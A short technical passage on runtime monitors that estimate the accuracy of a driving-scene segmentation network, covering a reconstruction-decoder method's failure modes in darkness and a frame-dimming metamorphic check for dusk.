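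In *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, Bär, Klingner and colleagues use no lidar. They train a decoder to reconstruct the camera image from the segmentation network's internal features, then predict mIoU from the quality of the reconstruction, measured as PSNR. When they tested a Cityscapes-trained network on KITTI instead of Cityscapes, average mIoU per image fell from 61.4% to 34.2% and PSNR fell from 29.4 to 20.6.

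The monitor can miss smaller differences in accuracy. On Cityscapes images from Lindau, the same network's mIoU was 12 points lower than on images from Frankfurt and Münster, yet the reconstructions were slightly better. Bär and colleagues also calibrated the monitor using only noise and attacks, and darkness could make its estimate of accuracy too high. PSNR depends on the absolute size of the errors in the reconstruction. If nightfall halves all the pixel values and the errors halve with them, PSNR rises by 6 decibels, and so the monitor's estimate rises too. The rise would be smaller if the decoder reconstructs dark images poorly, but the two effects can't be relied on to cancel.

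*MarMot* applies metamorphic relations while the car is driving, which suggests a better monitor for dusk. The car's computer could dim each frame by a further 10% and count the labels that change. This requires no daytime reference or second sensor, and the results on ImageNet-C give some reason to expect more changes where the network makes more errors. The extra dimming would reveal a label that the network is about to lose, but not a dark car that the network already labels "road" at both brightness levels.
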